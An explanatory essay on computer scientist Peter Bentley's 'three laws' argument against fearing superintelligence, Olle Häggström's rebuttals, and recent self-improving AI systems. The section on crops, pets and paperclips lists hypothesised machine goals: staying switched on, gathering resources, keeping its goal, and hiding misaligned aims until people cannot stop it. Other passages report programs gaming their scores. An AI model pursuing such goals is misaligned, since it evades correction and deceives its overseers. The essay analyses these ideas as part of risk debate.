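# Peter Bentley's case against fearing an AI apocalypse

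## Who is Peter Bentley, and what has Bentley said about AI as a threat to humanity?

Peter J. Bentley is a British computer scientist at University College London (UCL) who also writes popular science. His main contribution to the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is an essay published in March 2018, in which he called the fear of a runaway machine intelligence a fantasy and offered "three laws" to explain why. The essay is one of four in "Should we fear artificial intelligence?", a European Parliament report by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues that was also issued in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018).

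The fear is roughly that engineers will one day build a general AI, one that can handle the range of tasks a human can. It would program well enough to improve its own design, each new version would be better at making further improvements, and the process would soon produce a superintelligence, a machine that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence. Writers on the subject call this process an intelligence explosion, or the singularity, and many consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

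Many people have dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, but Bentley builds AI for a living and gave technical reasons. He argued that intelligence grows only under challenge (his first law), needs the right structure for each problem (the second), and needs exhaustive testing (the third). The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who had sat on a panel with him a few months earlier, replied in detail.

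### A career in evolved designs

Bentley earned a degree in computer science and AI in 1993 and a doctorate in 1996, according to Rise of AI's profile *Prof. Dr. Peter Bentley*. His thesis was about using simulated evolution to design solid objects by computer, and he has stayed close to that idea since. Autodesk's *Peter Bentley* lists him as an honorary professor at UCL, a visiting professor at the design software company Autodesk and a collaborating professor at KAIST, a Korean technical university, and credits him with more than 300 scientific papers and nine books. He was also chief technology officer of an AI company called Braintree from 2016 to 2019, so he was selling AI as well as studying it when he wrote the 2018 essay.

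Bentley's research is practical and covers many subjects. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Peter J Bentley* includes papers on evolving rules that flag suspicious insurance claims, optical fibres, the credit default swap market and combining readings from office sensors. Each of these projects is a separate program for a separate job, which is relevant background to Bentley's claim that AI as a whole is a collection of such programs.

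Bentley has also written popular books. *Digital Biology* (2002) is about technology that borrows from nature, and *Digitized* (2012) is about the science of computers. In the 2018 essay, he cites *Digitized* on AI's repeated bouts of hype, each followed by a collapse in funding, and his argument relies heavily on this history.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Bentley specialises in evolutionary algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, and breed and mutate the best. The genetic algorithm, which he worked with in his doctorate, is one variety.

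Suppose the job is to choose the cross-section of a wooden beam, in whole centimetres from 1 to 10 each way, so that it uses as little wood as possible and is still stiff enough. A beam's resistance to bending rises in proportion to its width and to the cube of its depth, so take width × depth³ as the measure of stiffness and let 1,000 be the least that will do. The score is the area of the cross-section, plus a fine of 50 if the beam is too floppy. Low scores are good. The program begins with four random beams:

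| Width (cm) | Depth (cm) | Stiffness | Area (cm²) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 250 (too floppy) | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 8 | 3,072 | 48 | 48 |
| 9 | 7 | 3,087 | 63 | 63 |
| 8 | 9 | 5,832 | 72 | 72 |

It discards the worst two and breeds the survivors by mixing their dimensions. One child takes its width from the first beam and its depth from the second, making it 2 by 8. Its stiffness is 1,024, just above the minimum, and its score is 16, a third of the best parent's. The other child, 6 by 5, is too floppy and drops out.

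The program then mutates a copy, making a small random change to it. For example, it might deepen the 2-by-8 beam to 2 by 10. The new beam scores 20, which is slightly worse, but it survives because it is still the second-best beam around. A later mutation trims its width to 1 cm. The result has a stiffness of exactly 1,000 and a score of 10, which no beam within the limits can beat.

The program arrived at deep, narrow beams by keeping the designs that scored well, without being given a rule that such beams are good. But a carpenter would know that a plank ten centimetres deep and one centimetre wide will twist and buckle sideways under a load. The scoring rule didn't account for twisting or buckling, so nothing in the program selected against designs that would fail that way.

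People who work with these algorithms collect such stories. Bentley co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) with Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and about fifty others. The paper gathers first-hand accounts of evolving programs that subverted their makers' intentions, exposed unnoticed bugs or produced unexpected adaptations. The co-authors suggest that such surprises may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. The paper came out in the same month as the Parliament's report. Its anecdotes concern artificial organisms in simulated worlds, which are far from superintelligence, but Bentley had good reason to know how a program can follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose.

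The beam also helps explain where the first law comes from. Once the program reaches 1 by 10, it stops improving, however long it runs, because its score can't go any higher. Someone who sets up such scores for a living will naturally think that intelligence grows only when something outside it requires it to.

### The Brussels workshop and the 2018 report

The essay grew out of a workshop at the European Parliament in Brussels on 19 October 2017. The Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which advises members on technical matters, hosted the workshop to discuss whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the Parliament, had requested it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture on long-run measures of human wellbeing, in which he argued that life has been getting better and that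 there is good reason for optimism in general. Four panellists then discussed AI specifically.

In *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, written for the Parliament, Boucher and Lawrie (2017) summarised Bentley as arguing that AI is good at specific tasks but does not have, and never will have, the general intelligence it would need to pose a significant threat. Häggström's blog post *A spectacularly uneven AI report* (2018) transcribes Bentley's remark from the video of the event that superhumanly intelligent AI "is not going to emerge, that's the point!" Bentley then called it "entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge".

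The other three panellists thought the question was more open. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, said that AI could affect people's lives in large and varied ways and that its development needs shaping. Häggström, of Chalmers University in Gothenburg, accepted that the chance of a very bad outcome may be small and is poorly understood, but argued that the outcome would be grave enough that we must take it seriously. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, wanted to stop debating optimism versus pessimism and discuss managing risk, with international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

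People in the room disagreed about whether superintelligence will come and whether it would be dangerous if it did. Bentley flatly denied that it will come. In a short passage of the essay, he also denies, as a fallback, that it would be dangerous. Pinker mostly disputed the danger. According to Häggström, Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to give a machine bad goals or program it to preserve itself at all costs, and suggested that the frightening scenarios project a typically male psychology onto a machine that might just as well turn out compassionate. He also worried that a public already anxious about nuclear war and the climate might give up on the future if warned of one more catastrophe, and he recalled that the Millennium bug had not caused a global disaster.

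Häggström's reply to the point about public anxiety is hard to refute. If the danger is unreal, we don't need that argument to ignore it, and if the danger is real, ignoring it is a terrible idea. On bad goals, he had described to the meeting about twenty minutes earlier how a machine might come to protect itself without anyone programming it to.

After the event, the four panellists wrote up their positions, though Pinker did not, and STOA published them in March 2018. Philip Boucher, the official in charge, let them choose their own arguments and style. Brundage's chapter defends what he calls conditional optimism, the view that if humanity gets through the technical, ethical and political difficulties, AI could do enormous good by speeding up work, helping people and institutions to coordinate, and freeing people from jobs they do not want. Metzinger lists risks that range from unemployment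 and autonomous weapons to machines that can suffer, and calls for legislation. Häggström outlines why the wrong kind of breakthrough might be an existential risk. Bentley's chapter, "The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence: Dispelling Common Myths", comes first.

Bentley's essay also got the warmest treatment in the preface. Giménez Barbat, a member of the Parliament, writes that the essay exposes one of the most widespread myths about AI, and she calls the idea that AI could make robots want to rule the world pure science fiction. She concludes that lawmakers should not legislate about problems that do not exist.

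Pinker endorsed the report twice. His recommendation for the launch, printed in Boucher (2018), *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, praises a "superb collection, from real experts". That praise covers all four chapters, including the two whose authors take catastrophic risk most seriously, so it cannot count as support for Bentley in particular. A few days after publication, Pinker wrote on Twitter that he "especially" recommended Bentley's chapter and that he makes similar arguments in his own book *Enlightenment Now*. Häggström, who quotes the tweet, found it astonishing. The tweet adds little evidence for or against Bentley's view, since Pinker is a psychologist and Bentley claims that one should listen to the people who build the machines.

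### Do the builders know best?

Bentley opens the essay by writing that a wave of opinion about AI has come from laypeople, politicians, philosophers, entrepreneurs and interest groups, but seldom from "the people who understand AI the most". He means the computer scientists and engineers who spend their days building intelligent software, testing it and putting it into products. He presents the essay as the balanced and informed view of one of them.

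This is partly right. Builders know what their programs can do at present better than a philosopher reading press releases does. In 2017 and 2018, much popular writing on AI mistook success at one task for something like general ability, and an engineer was well placed to correct it. But knowing what programs can do now doesn't give builders special insight into what they will do in the future. Häggström points out that nobody thinks farmers have a privileged view of where agriculture will be in fifty years. Forecasting the wheat business is a different skill from growing wheat, and it requires economics, climate science and humility.

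Bentley relied heavily on this step at the workshop. Häggström was an opponent, but his summary of Bentley's case fits the essay well. He reports that Bentley argued from what he and other developers have learned from experience: all progress takes hard work, each new algorithm solves one specific problem, and an early success soon runs into diminishing returns. Häggström answers with a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk. Researchers working with today's methods will find the work hard five years before a breakthrough, and they will probably find it hard one year before. The difficulty of the work is therefore poor evidence about whether a breakthrough is near or far off, and even weaker evidence that one will never come.

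The other weakness is that people who build AI disagree about the danger. Häggström names Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan as leading AI researchers who take the catastrophic scenarios seriously, and surveys find the field divided. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, shares Bentley's skepticism. In late 2017 he likened worry about killer AI to someone in the nineteenth century fearing that cars would destroy humanity because no one had yet worked out brakes and safety belts. Since Russell and LeCun both build AI and disagree about where it leads, experience building AI doesn't settle the question, and readers have to examine the arguments.

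Pinker ran into the same difficulty when he tried to present the experts as being on one side. In *Enlightenment Now* he listed Russell among those publicly sceptical of an AI catastrophe. The writer Phil Torres objected, and Pinker defended himself by quoting Russell's phrase "there are reasons for optimism". Häggström checked the source and found that the phrase introduces a list of precautions people could take to avert the danger, which suggests that Russell believed the risk was real.

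Bentley's essay may contain the best argument against trusting builders as forecasters. "We are terrible at predicting the future," he writes near the end, adding that even world experts nearly always get it completely wrong. His example is Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing and clearly a builder himself, who said in 1961 that something close to the robot of science fiction would come out of the laboratory within ten or fifteen years. Bentley fairly uses the story to warn against excited predictions, but a confident "never" is also a prediction. Häggström noticed this too, and remarked that Bentley was the only one of the four contributors who claimed to know how things would turn out.

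Bentley's position is even odder given a footnote in his essay, where he says that we do not understand how the biological brain works, why some of our best AI methods work, or how to improve them. He thinks this ignorance slows progress, and it may well do so, but it is also a reason to be careful about saying what those methods will never do.

### The later books and the press

Bentley's next popular book on the subject was *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020). According to the publisher, its lessons range from the origins of the field, through the algorithms that control robots and how computers take in sensory information and language, to emotional intelligence, unpredictable environments and imagination. The science writer Brian Clegg gave it four stars in a 2020 review on a blog about popular science books, and found it unusually readable for a book by a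 professor. Clegg called it broadly positive about AI but frank about some of its shortcomings. Bentley writes, for instance, that we may take a long time to accept driverless cars.

Clegg credits Bentley with "a reasonable suppression" of some people's tendency to worry too much about AI taking over. The book therefore seems to keep to Bentley's 2018 position, at least as one sympathetic reader understood it. Clegg does complain that the book needed more on why it is so hard to see how an AI reached a decision, how easily people can fool these systems, and the millions of examples they need to learn what a child picks up from a handful.

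Bentley is more direct in a list of favourite books he wrote for a readers' website. The page is undated, but he says there that he has spent 25 years getting computers to think and invent, which suggests about 2021 if the 25 years start from his doctorate. His first choice is Robert Elliott Smith's *Rage Inside the Machine*, on the prejudices of algorithms. He tells anyone who wants to know what can go wrong with AI to read it and to skip "singularities or other such nonsense". He adds that this is not the Rob Smith who writes about artificial superintelligence, whose books "definitely do not make this list". He also picks Margaret Boden's *AI: Its Nature and Future*, because it explains why intelligence is much harder to make than many pundits suppose, and Harry Collins's *Artifictional Intelligence*, for its level-headed treatment of hype.

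Bentley does take seriously the way present-day software affects people who never asked for it, "often not in a good way", but he dismisses the singularity. On the same page he says, partly as a joke, that he still knows "nothing at all about real or artificial intelligence", and wonders whether anyone does. That admission is hard to square with his certainty about what cannot happen.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and produce working computer code with one underlying model. Its release gave Bentley an obvious occasion to say whether he still thought that AI comes as separate programs for separate tasks. He later wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks* (2024), a 224-page book published by Michael O'Mara. The publisher's description mentions ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and includes the question of what AI can really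 do, now and in the future. It doesn't give Bentley's answer, which shouldn't be guessed from the description.

Most of his journalism from these years is on other subjects. He answers readers' questions for the magazine BBC Science Focus, which lists two dozen of his pieces on its page *Dr Peter Bentley*. They cover cold batteries, biometric passports, robot vacuum cleaners, how to spot a deepfake, how much AI will change the film industry, and why AI, if it is so intelligent, cannot identify a set of traffic lights. None of the titles is about extinction or machines beyond human control.

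The closest he comes is a short answer on humanoid robots, *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, which he wrote after ChatGPT appeared. To people who expected advances in deep learning to make such robots the next great breakthrough, Bentley points out that in 2012 much of the car industry promised fully autonomous vehicles by 2020, spent billions, and then almost entirely gave up. A humanoid robot is much more complicated than a car, has to cope with more varied surroundings and raises immense safety problems, so he puts mass production "well beyond the horizon". He reasons, as he did in 2018, that promises run ahead of engineering and that the world is too varied to master quickly. But here he is discussing physical machines and the difficulty of bringing them to market. Language models don't need bodies, and he doesn't say whether they have changed his mind about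 general AI.

As far as the public record shows, Bentley's view has not changed. But his last clear statement on superintelligence, the line about singularities and nonsense, seems to come from a year or so before ChatGPT. His silence on the subject since then could mean that he still finds it too silly to discuss or that he has had second thoughts.

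## Could an AI make itself superintelligent, and would it harm people?

Bentley answers the idea of an intelligence explosion with his first law, that difficulty breeds intelligence. He took it from artificial life, a field in which researchers let simulated organisms compete and reproduce. In these experiments, he writes, intelligence appears only when an organism's future depends on solving pressing problems that are varied and hard to foresee. He finds the same pattern in nature, where living things get through most of their difficulties without a brain, few species have evolved one, and even fewer have a complex one.

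His example is the software that police use to read number plates. Suppose someone gave it the ability to modify itself. It would still have only number plates to read, so it would never become more intelligent, because extra intelligence would be a waste of effort. To turn a simple AI into a general one, people would have to feed it harder and more varied problems, develop new algorithms for them and keep the ones that worked. As an argument, it goes like this:

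1. Intelligence grows only when success depends on solving new and varied problems.
2. An AI meets such problems only if people supply them.
3. So an AI becomes only as intelligent as people push it to become, and none will run away from us.

Bentley defends the claim about growth at some length, but he mostly takes it for granted that the problems must come from people.

### Why evolutionary programs stall

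Anyone who has worked with evolutionary algorithms will recognise the first step. Leaving the beam program on overnight would not have produced a bridge.

Newer systems stall too. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of evolutionary programs in which a language model rewrites the candidate solutions. Each run had 100 rounds to solve a fixed problem in mathematics or competitive programming. Runs usually made a large gain and then stopped improving. A typical programming run had found its best solution by about the halfway point, and most of its rounds led nowhere. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some of the apparent progress also came from overfitting, meaning that the systems had tuned their answers to the visible score. When the researchers rescored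 the programming solutions on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems.

That is good evidence for Bentley's view of search on a fixed task. But the task partly determines where a run levels off. A beam has a best possible score, and a number-plate reader can do no better than read every plate. Other goals, such as making money or beating a rival who is also improving, have no such limit.

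The second step also fits poorly with how evolution worked in nature. Nobody designed a series of harder and harder challenges for our ancestors. Much of the difficulty came from other animals, which were also evolving, so each improvement on one side made life harder for the other. Programmers were already using a similar method, called self-play, before Bentley's essay appeared. A program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. By 2017, DeepMind had used self-play to reach superhuman strength at Go and chess. People still chose the game and defined what counted as winning, but they did not supply the harder opponents.

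### Programs that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from board games to reasoning. A language model both invented small programming puzzles and solved them. In each puzzle, the model has to work out what a program will output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. Ordinary software runs the code and checks the answer, so no person has to mark it.

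The model is rewarded for inventing puzzles of the right difficulty, a job that Bentley assigned to people. It tries each new puzzle several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so with eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 for a puzzle that the model solves twice and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model can only just solve, and as it improves, it has to invent harder ones to keep being rewarded.

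The researchers started this process with a single program that returns whatever it receives. They gave the model no human-written puzzles, yet its average score on standard mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points in one version and 15.2 in another. Comparable models trained on programming problems chosen by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

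As for the first law, this result refutes the claim that people must supply each new challenge. But it doesn't show that a machine can improve independently of its makers. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of puzzle and the software that checks the answers, and they began with a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. The gains also came on tests in mathematics and programming, where answers are much easier for a computer to check than a business plan or a theory of history.

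### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, is closer to Bentley's own work. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones to make new candidates. An evaluator, which the user normally provides, then scores them. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that its uses include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Multiplying matrices takes up much of a neural network's computing time, so an AI that speeds it up helps, in a small way, to build later AI systems.

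Bentley could fairly cite AlphaEvolve in support of his case, because people still do a great deal of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a programmer beginning each project by writing the instructions, a first program and the scoring code. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

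The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case for Bentley. Jeff Clune, who had worked with him on the 2018 collection of stories about digital evolution, was a senior author on the paper that introduced it. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tests each change instead. Bentley, citing Rice's theorem, had said that any self-modifying AI would have to test its changes.

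The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Then it repeats a cycle:

- It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
- The parent examines the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
- The copy takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

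After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a sensible engineer might make, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of the whole file, or having it try several solutions and choose the best. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the repair jobs and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

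A number-plate reader that gets better at reading plates is no better at rewriting itself, so Bentley is right that self-modification would do little for it. But rewriting a coding agent is a coding job, so an agent that improves at coding may also improve at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off.

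Still, this was far from an intelligence explosion. The agents changed the tools and routines around a language model but could not change the model itself. People chose the tests, and the rules for picking parents stayed fixed. One run was expensive and took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial systems. Later work has already eased some of those limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. The same paper traces this line of research back to artificial life, the field from which Bentley took his first law. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

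### Is AI speeding up AI research?

For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to speed up AI research as a whole, which involves much more than refining coding tools. Häggström pointed out in a 2021 blog post, *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, that an AI might not need to be general to do this. It could lack many ordinary human abilities and still be very good at building AI. His example is a program that solves Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a maze, at a superhuman level. The program apparently never learned what every human player soon notices, that a box pushed into a corner stays stuck.

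The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so the test measured judgement about experiments rather than programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

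Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. There were only eight problems, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Putting the new trend into an existing forecasting model raised the probability of a runaway driven by research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend will last and that their problems resemble work at the leading laboratories. They also found that the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, had not accelerated.

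A person chose the problem in each of these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problem as part of research taste, but TasteVal leaves it out. Kanke (2026) came closer to testing it in *rTaste*, which gave six leading models seven recent papers and asked them to propose and rank follow-up experiments. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. The models' top-ranked proposals did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first one each model wrote down.

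So far, people still choose most of the problems, as Bentley said. But he gives no good reason why they always must, and his conclusion would not follow even if they did. AI companies are setting their systems harder problems as fast as they can, so "only as intelligent as we push it to become" may be very intelligent. People could also set an AI's problems and still lose control of it.

### Crops, pets and paperclips

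Bentley also sees "no evidence" that a superintelligence would want to harm us, even if people could build one. He suspects that people who fear this are thinking of human beings, who are violent, and he notes that AI does not have a human mind. He argues that AIs will evolve alongside us and that we will shape them to our needs, as we have shaped crops, livestock and pets. Our cats and dogs do not want to kill us all, and he expects a more advanced AI to fit so closely into our lives that it would no more want to kill us than to kill itself.

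In *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, Häggström calls the "no evidence" remark deeply dishonest. Bentley had cited Häggström's book on the subject and heard his talk in Brussels, and Häggström thought Bentley should at least have explained what was wrong with the theory in that talk. Dishonesty is hard to prove, but Bentley did leave the theory unanswered.

Häggström calls it the Omohundro-Bostrom theory, after the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He sets it out in his own chapter of the report by Bentley and colleagues. One half is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Intelligence here means the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever the goal is. The other half, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that a wide range of final goals will lead a machine to the same instrumental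 goals, the ones it pursues because they help with something else. Häggström lists five:

- staying switched on
- getting hardware and other resources
- improving its own software and hardware
- keeping its final goal unchanged
- if that goal conflicts with human values, hiding the fact until people can no longer stop it

In Bostrom's paperclip story, an advanced AI runs a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep trying to improve it, and one day, more or less by accident, they make it good enough to start improving itself. It becomes superintelligent and converts the planet, including us, into paperclips. Häggström says he knows of nobody who fears this literally. The example is deliberately silly, to show that a disaster doesn't require a mad scientist or malice.

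Häggström rejects the objection that a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is a stupid goal, because it is stupid only by our standards. If the machine considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would still have its original goal while deciding, so it would judge the switch by which goal would lead to more paperclips. It would almost certainly keep the goal it has.

On this theory, a machine could kill people without any "wish to harm", simply because they were in its way. The theory also bears on the first law, because the task of making more paperclips never ends. A machine that could see that greater intelligence would help would have a reason to seek it, even if no one set it a new problem.

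The comparison with pets is limited because breeders were cleverer than the animals they bred, worked over many generations and could get rid of the dangerous ones. With a superintelligence, people would be the less intelligent party. Häggström compares our position to that of chimpanzees, whose future now depends more on human decisions than on their own. Breeding also selects for what the breeder can see, as with the beam that would buckle sideways. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their self-improving agents, but warned that if a test leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make a small fault worse with each generation.

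Bentley has a point about today's products, since companies do shape their models to suit customers, and a company whose model attacked its users would soon lose them. Häggström also wants people to give AI goals that suit us, before it is powerful enough to resist. Bentley simply expects this to happen, while Häggström regards it as a very difficult research problem.

### How solid is the theory?

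Häggström has tested the theory harder than Bentley did. His paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) looks for weaknesses in four places:

- **Goals that refer to the machine itself.** Nothing superintelligent could have the final goal of staying less intelligent than a dog, so orthogonality has at least some contrived exceptions.
- **Physics.** The physicist Max Tegmark has asked whether a goal that people state in everyday words would still have a definite meaning for a machine that understood the world as particles.
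- **Moral realism.** If there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them and act on them, whatever its makers had programmed.
- **Human motivation.** People are intelligent, but our goals are muddled and changeable, and it is often unclear which of them are final.

Häggström concluded that these objections are "far from conclusive" but are reason for caution about any prediction from the theory, which he thought needed more rigorous foundations. Others have tried to supply these with mathematical proofs that AI systems will tend to seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading proofs face five challenges. Häggström has not abandoned the theory. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the standard case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence",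 Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the case survives. His plausible argument that a superintelligence could be dangerous may be enough to support his limited claim that the risk deserves attention, but Bentley needs much more certainty to dismiss the risk.

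## Does every new problem need a new algorithm?

Bentley's second law is that intelligence requires the right structure. In his chapter of the report by Bentley and colleagues, he argues that the organisation of neurons is what matters. He is answering people who think that a machine with a trillion simulated neurons will be cleverer than a human because a human brain has only a hundred billion. Seeing, moving muscles and storing memories each need a different neural structure. An animal with few neurons can be astonishingly clever if they are arranged well.

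A new kind of problem may need a structure that nobody has built before. People have to invent it and add it without disrupting the structures that already work, which Bentley calls extremely difficult. He thinks the human brain shows that this leads to many layers of structures, each working carefully with the older ones. He adds that researchers still know little about which structures suit which problems, and that this is why the AIs of 2018 were so narrow.

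At the workshop, Bentley argued from experience that each new algorithm solves one problem and soon runs into diminishing returns, which supports the same conclusion. If he is right, general AI would take an endless series of inventions, and no single breakthrough could set off an intelligence explosion. In the essay, he also cites two mathematical theorems in support.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

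David Wolpert published one version of the theorem in 1996 and another with William Macready in 1997. They proved that no search or learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose three closed boxes, a, b and c, each hold a 0 or a 1, and at least one holds a 1. There are seven ways to fill them, and the goal is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. If you open a, then b, then c, you need one look in the four cases where a holds a 1, two looks in the two cases where a holds a 0 and b holds a 1, and three looks in the one case where only c holds a 1. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 looks over seven cases, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57. Every other order gives the same average. Changing the order along the way doesn't help, because until you find a 1 you have seen only zeros.

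The same is true of learning. Suppose you open a and b and have to guess c. The rules "guess the same as a" and "guess the opposite of a" are each right in four of the eight cases.

If you know that c holds a 1, four cases remain, and opening c first always takes one look. The order a, b, c takes one look in two of those cases, two looks in another and three looks in the last, an average of 1.75. Knowing one fact about the boxes makes one method better than another.

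Häggström's main reply is that the theorem, which he calls an utter triviality, does not apply to our world. He argues that nothing beats brute force in a world with no structure at all, but that our world has structure. He had made the same point about ten years earlier in a paper against the creationist William Dembski, who used the theorem to suggest that biological evolution could not work. Häggström accuses Bentley of trying the same trick on superintelligence.

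That is rude, but the mathematics supports him. Evolutionary algorithms, Bentley's own field, depend on problems having structure. A slightly deeper beam is slightly stiffer, so designs similar to a good one tend to be good too, and breeding from the best designs works. If the designs' scores were random, an evolutionary algorithm would do no better than guessing.

The theorem's average also gives almost all its weight to problems that nobody will ever meet. One way to measure the pattern in data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten digits, and the rest are close to random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets compress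 very well, and that seemingly unrelated problems can share the same kind of structure. A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well on many of them, without an expert choosing a new learner each time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that anything is equally likely to happen next "misguided" for any real situation.

Part of Bentley's argument holds. Every learner needs assumptions that fit its problems, and a specialist may still beat a generalist at the specialist's own job. He also words his conclusion carefully, saying that people need a new algorithm for each new problem if they want the *most effective* intelligence. But a superintelligence would only have to be clearly better than people, not the best possible at everything, and the theorem applies to people as well.

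### Can an AI be sure of its own changes?

The other is Rice's theorem, which is about what programs do rather than how their code looks. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it always adds two numbers correctly. His proof covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program adds two numbers correctly. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P to the end, ignores the result and then adds the two numbers. The new program adds correctly if P finishes, but never reaches the addition if P runs for ever. So the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes, which Turing had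 shown to be impossible.

Bentley concludes that a self-modifying AI could never tell whether a change works in all cases without trying it out. But the theorem only rules out a single checker for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as engineers have done for a compiler called CompCert and for seL4, the core of an operating system. Trying out a change also doesn't show that it works in all cases. A program that adds whole numbers of any size, for example, has infinitely many possible inputs, so no amount of testing covers them all.

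Human designers face the same limit. No engineer can predict without error what every possible program will do, but software still improves because programmers only need changes that usually help. The self-improving coding agents of 2025 also relied on such changes. If anything, Rice's theorem should worry people who want guarantees of safety, because it also rules out a general checker that could tell, for any AI program, whether it will ever do something harmful.

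### The brain as a counterexample

Häggström counters the argument from experience with the human brain. Its software can solve open-ended problems, so such algorithms exist, whatever developers have managed so far. Bentley's essay contains an answer of sorts. He writes that a brain has many neural structures, each designed for a different sub-problem, and uses them in different combinations for different tasks. Engineers cannot make such brains, so they build a specialised solution for each problem and use it in isolation.

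This may be a fair description of a brain, but it doesn't support the law. No brain structure evolved for driving, chess or filling in a tax return. People learn these things with the structures they already have, so the brain doesn't need a new part for every new problem.

Häggström had already answered the appeal to hard work with Yudkowsky's point that the work would probably feel just as hard a year before a breakthrough. He also complains that Bentley spends much of the chapter on a straw man, the idea that faster computers will create superintelligence by themselves. Häggström writes that no serious thinker believes this, not even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the singularity. In a later post he gives what he takes to be the usual expert view, that superintelligence requires the right software but more computing power improves the chances of creating that software.

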